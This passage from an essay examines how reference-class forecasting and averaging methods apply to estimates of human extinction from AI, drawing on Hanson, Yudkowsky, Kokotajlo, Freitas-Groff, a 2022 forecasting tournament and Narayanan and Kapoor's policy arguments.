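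|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past did not change the students' predictions until they connected it with the task in front of them. Their predictions then became less optimistic but no more accurate, because the students were now as likely to guess too late as too early.

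The base rate alone would have been a poor predictor here. The students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment about three days early when they had one week and five days early when they had two. Buehler and colleagues also asked observers to predict when the students would finish. The observers relied more on the students' past records and were too pessimistic.

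### Railways and the euro

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the outside view into a method for large projects, which he describes in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Planners first used it on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. It has three steps:

1. Find a class of similar projects that people have completed.
2. Work out how often those projects overran their budgets, and by how much. This normally takes at least ten projects.
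3. Decide where in that range the new project belongs.

An Oxford Global Project report on a later extension of the Edinburgh trams repeats an official warning that the last step is partly intuitive, so it can reintroduce optimism.

In 2004 Britain's Department for Transport published figures for how much planners should add to their estimates:

| Type of project | For a 50% chance of staying within budget | For an 80% chance |
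|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

A railway estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £157 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it. The choice of class still matters. The department put guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with rail, so two rather similar schemes get additions of 15% and 40%. But planners can check this choice against what guided buses turn out to cost. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) revised the figures with newer data.

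Geopolitical events are harder to classify. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent twenty years studying forecasters, and in *Superforecasting* he and Dan Gardner write that the best ones typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but Tetlock said a Greek exit still belonged to several familiar classes: failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency conversions.

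Tetlock's example has its own reference class problem, since negotiations probably fail much more often than countries change currency against their will. A forecaster has to use judgement to weigh the three rates. This is tolerable because everybody sees whether Greece leaves or stays, so people can score the forecaster's judgement. After enough questions, they can tell who weighs classes well.

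Theses, railways and diplomatic crises all come in large numbers, and their outcomes vary and become known within a few years. The survival record has none of these advantages. The experiments also found that people are too optimistic about their own projects, a bias called the planning fallacy, and that looking at past cases helps by correcting it. Someone who fears AI is making a gloomy forecast about other people's work, so the planning fallacy gives little reason to think the forecast is too high or too low.

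### Reference class tennis

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson compared AI with four past "singularities", his term for sudden moves to much faster growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. By his figures, brains doubled in size every 34 million years, early human populations every 230,000 years and farming societies every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He inferred that another singularity would be well overdue within a century and that afterwards the economy would double every week to a month. Because early adopters had gained less of an advantage each time, he expected "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world."

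This forecast is more precise than its evidence supports. Four growth rates give only three speed-ups, of roughly 150, 270 and 60 times. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by these gives new doubling times of five, three and fourteen weeks. The rates also measure different things, since they include growth in both brain size and the economy.

Hanson warned readers to expect excuses for why the next singularity would be an exception, like the excuses made for internet companies during the dotcom boom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that AI fits other classes just as well. One blogger had put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true. Yudkowsky offered a class containing the origin of life and the start of deliberate design by humans, which suggests that people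 who expect things to go on much as before will look foolish. In this "reference class tennis", as he calls it, supporters of whichever forecast came true could say afterwards that AI had resembled their class all along.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for student homework, where past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, and much the same forces affect them all. Predicting the next assignment is like drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing many.

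On its own, comparing similarities is a weak test of whether a case belongs in a reference class, because it is easier to pass when the class is loose. A bicycle and a hydrogen bomb have so little in common that advanced AI may differ from either no more than they differ from each other, so AI would pass as a member of "all technologies". It would fail for a tight class such as nuclear warheads, which closely resemble one another. Requiring that similar forces also be at work in every case would rule out a class containing both bicycles and bombs.

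Others have replied that whether cases come from the same barrel is always a matter of degree. Even someone who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years has to assume this year is like the others. That's true, but the assumption is much easier to defend for shopping than for AI.

In the comments under the essay, Hanson denied trying to end the conversation. He had discussed the details of the case at length, and he thought that calling a kind of argument weak was not the same as forbidding it. He saw inside and outside views as differing by degree, with inside views using deeper concepts and longer chains of reasoning than outside views, which use surface features whose value is widely known. He wanted to know how well people had done in the past when they relied on concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving".

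This demand is reasonable, but it applies to his own side too. On aliens, Hanson thought the obvious outside view was the record of past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't the trend in that record, if contacts had become more peaceful as technology advanced. The same history can support fear or reassurance, depending on whether one uses the record or the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that people in such disputes first decide what they believe, then look for a class that supports it.

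Hanson's forecasts also show how much a forecast can depend on the reference class. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because the current AI boom looked like earlier ones. A century now looks far too long, since no earlier boom produced a system that could disprove a central conjecture in discrete geometry. His class of growth transitions had suggested a much shorter wait for the next great change. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because that change need not come from AI, but they would have led people to prepare for the coming century in very different ways.

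A cleverer candidate came up in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list discussion in which Hanson took part. One participant proposed collecting all past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Another replied that if a reference class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call it an outside view. The proposal deserves more credit than that, because such predictions are numerous and their outcomes vary. But it measures the reliability of people who make such predictions, and it would put an atomic physicist in 1935 in the same class as a street preacher announcing the end of the world.

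### Kokotajlo's proposal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, once urged his colleagues to use the outside view more. By 2021 he had changed his mind and proposed that they stop using the term. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His lists of what people called outside views and inside views both included one well-known model of AI progress.

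He accepts each of these methods where it is appropriate, but objects that the experiments supported only the original one and that the others share its reputation without that evidence. He wants people to say which method they are using, and to say "analogy" when they have only a few loosely similar cases.

Yudkowsky agreed that people abused the term "outside view" but doubted that discouraging it would help. He predicted that they would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" and keep choosing the class that gave the answer they wanted. Another commenter thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. He also worried that most people still pay too little attention to past cases, and that discouraging the term might make their reasoning worse.

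In Kokotajlo's terms, Miron's bet on the pattern of failed warnings is a correction for bias, because it rests on how often alarmed people have been wrong. Humanity's record of surviving past inventions is a base rate. If most warnings about technology came from people who knew little about it, the bias correction would be much weaker against warnings from AI researchers, but the base rate would be unaffected.

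### Averaging the classes

Freitas-Groff gives the fullest answer to the charge of reference class tennis. He thinks a base rate should start a conversation instead of ending it, and that some classes are more plausible than others, no matter how many classes people propose. A spread of classes also shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. In his data, reaching a high risk of extinction from AI requires giving a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals, while the easiest way to reach a risk far below 1% is to compare AI with asteroids and other known threats. Few of his classes support a risk above 50%.

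This is useful even to someone who rejects all the numbers, because it shifts the disagreement from a percentage to which comparison is better. It can't produce a single figure, though, so he has to average to get one.

He weights estimates equally by default, but reduces the weight of two that measure nearly the same thing so that they don't count twice. He gives more weight to a class that seems much more informative, so newly intelligent species get the most, followed by known extinction threats. He published his spreadsheet so that others could try their own weights.

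He also averages in two ways. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities, each multiplied by its weight. The geometric mean works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

1. Turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p).
2. Multiply the odds together and take the nth root, where n is the number of estimates. With unequal weights, raise each one to the power of its weight instead.
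3. Turn the result back into a probability.

For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean about 1%. The arithmetic mean stays near the largest estimate, while the geometric mean is sensitive to the smallest estimate's order of magnitude.

Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean for extinction within fifty years is 3.75% and his geometric mean is 0.032%, so the averaging rule alone changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred. The table below compares this with the effect of other choices. The equal-weight rows are new calculations from his averages for the five classes.

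| Classes and weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five, his weights | 3.75% | 0.032% |
| All five, equal weights | 2.6% | 0.087% |
| Equal weights, without known extinction threats | 3.2% | 0.34% |
| Equal weights, without newly intelligent species | 1.6% | 0.055% |

Leaving out asteroids and the other known threats barely changes the arithmetic mean but quadruples the geometric mean. Someone playing reference class tennis can therefore get a low figure by using the geometric mean and adding one very safe class, or a high figure by using the arithmetic mean and adding one very dangerous class.

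Estimates of zero are a further problem because a single one makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are. Freitas-Groff therefore replaces each zero with the next lowest estimate, a practice statisticians call winsorising. If three estimates are 0, 1% and 4%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a geometric mean of 1.6%. Replacing it with one in a million, which is also a fair reading of "practically zero", gives about 0.07%. Winsorising probably also explains why the geometric mean in his figures for AI systems to date is twice the arithmetic mean, which is impossible when both are calculated from the same numbers.

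The better rule depends on why the estimates differ. A geometric mean is sensible when several people are measuring one quantity and their errors tend to multiply or divide it, and forecasters often pool their predictions this way. Freitas-Groff's estimates differ because each class reflects a different view of what kind of thing advanced AI is. Someone who gives a 10% chance that AI is like a newly dominant species, and thinks that would mean a 50% risk, is committed to a total risk of at least 5%, however safe the other classes are. An arithmetic mean preserves this minimum, while a geometric mean can fall below it, so the arithmetic mean of 3.75% is the more defensible summary of his classes. It still assumes that exactly one comparison is right, although AI may combine the features of several classes.

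Tetlock advises adjusting after finding a base rate, and Freitas-Groff suggests adjusting the odds by how strongly an argument favours catastrophe. Evidence that is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't raises an estimate of 3.75% to 10.5%, but raises the geometric mean of 0.032% to only 0.1%. Reaching 10.5% from the geometric mean would take evidence about 360 times as likely, so the choice between two kinds of average can change the estimate more than most of the arguments people have about AI.

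### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried another way to get an answer. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with Tetlock among the organizers. Over several months, specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions about world events, estimated various risks and tried to persuade each other. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

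| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and both lie between Freitas-Groff's two averages. The participants had a financial incentive to persuade others, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

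Nobody could wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. In an earlier test on the effects of Covid policies, this method had done as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for forecasts of extinction, because it assumes that people who try harder get closer to the truth. When there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to copy the last published median.

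Most participants explained their forecasts with stories about what AI might do once it was powerful, rather than with base rates or quantitative models. In one story, AI cooled the planet to make computers run faster and wiped out humanity by accident. In another, it looked for resources in space and left people alone. Superforecasters do well on elections and wars partly because they start from how often such events happen, but that habit helped them little here.

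Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The institute reported in 2025 that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July. Both groups had also given low odds to the scores that AI achieved on standard tests, and the superforecasters' odds were lower. These results are a reason not to assume that superforecasters are better than specialists on questions about AI. They are weaker evidence that the superforecasters' extinction figure is too low, because faster progress makes extinction more likely only if people can't control the result.

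### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing it from a reliable theory, or showing a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction risk from AI.

Critics of forecasts of extinction by AI argue that past cases can't support an estimate because there is no usable reference class. They grant that this is a matter of degree, since even car insurers choose their classes partly by intuition. But a different choice of class might change an insurer's figure by 20%, and Greece's possible exit from the euro was far less unusual than extinction by AI. They say animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build a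 superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory works for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extend the pattern to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has equations that predict either.

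Their argument about track records is less familiar. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. When the real risk is one in a million, he overstates it ten-thousandfold. His record would hardly show it:

- If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, his habit affects only one forecast in a hundred.
- On those forecasts it costs him about a hundredth of a point under the logarithmic score, which rewards people for the probability they gave to what happened. Averaged over all his forecasts, that is about one ten-thousandth of a point.
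- Luck moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3 points. To be confident of seeing such a small difference through that much noise, one needs around a hundred million forecasts.

Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion. So a superforecaster's excellent record on ordinary events can't show whether 0.38% should have been 0.0001%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters tend to overestimate the risk of extinction from AI. People who join the field tend to believe already that AI will be powerful, and logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of zero if the event happens, so it is prudent to round up. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody would be left to be penalized for underestimating extinction, and superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress.

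As one of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out, the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a forecast about existential risk, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

A government has to act on some estimate of the risk, even if it never writes one down. If the experts' estimates are unreliable, the true risk could be much lower or much higher than they suggest, and the higher possibilities affect the average more. If officials think the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, their overall estimate should be about 5%. Disagreement among experts over which figure is right doesn't justify acting as if the risk were 0.01%.

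Narayanan and Kapoor's answer rests more on political principle than on probability. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so supporters of restrictions must justify their figures and opponents have less to prove. This argument is persuasive for burdensome restrictions on activities that mainly affect the people who choose them, but less so when one company's decision could endanger everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves approve of the rules that stopped steamboat operators from passing their risks on to others.

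Another reader pointed out that a forecast of extinction from AI includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Better reference classes would not remove this difficulty. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that governments would deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but governments would still need to deflect it. Similarly, a superforecaster who says 0.38% may be counting on precautions that a minister decides to skip because the figure is so low. A government needs one estimate with a given policy and another without it, and the tournament's headline figures provide neither.

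Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low agreed, but asked that policies also do good if it is high. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents does some good in both cases. A long halt to AI development does badly if the risk is negligible, and leaving companies to police themselves does badly if it is high.
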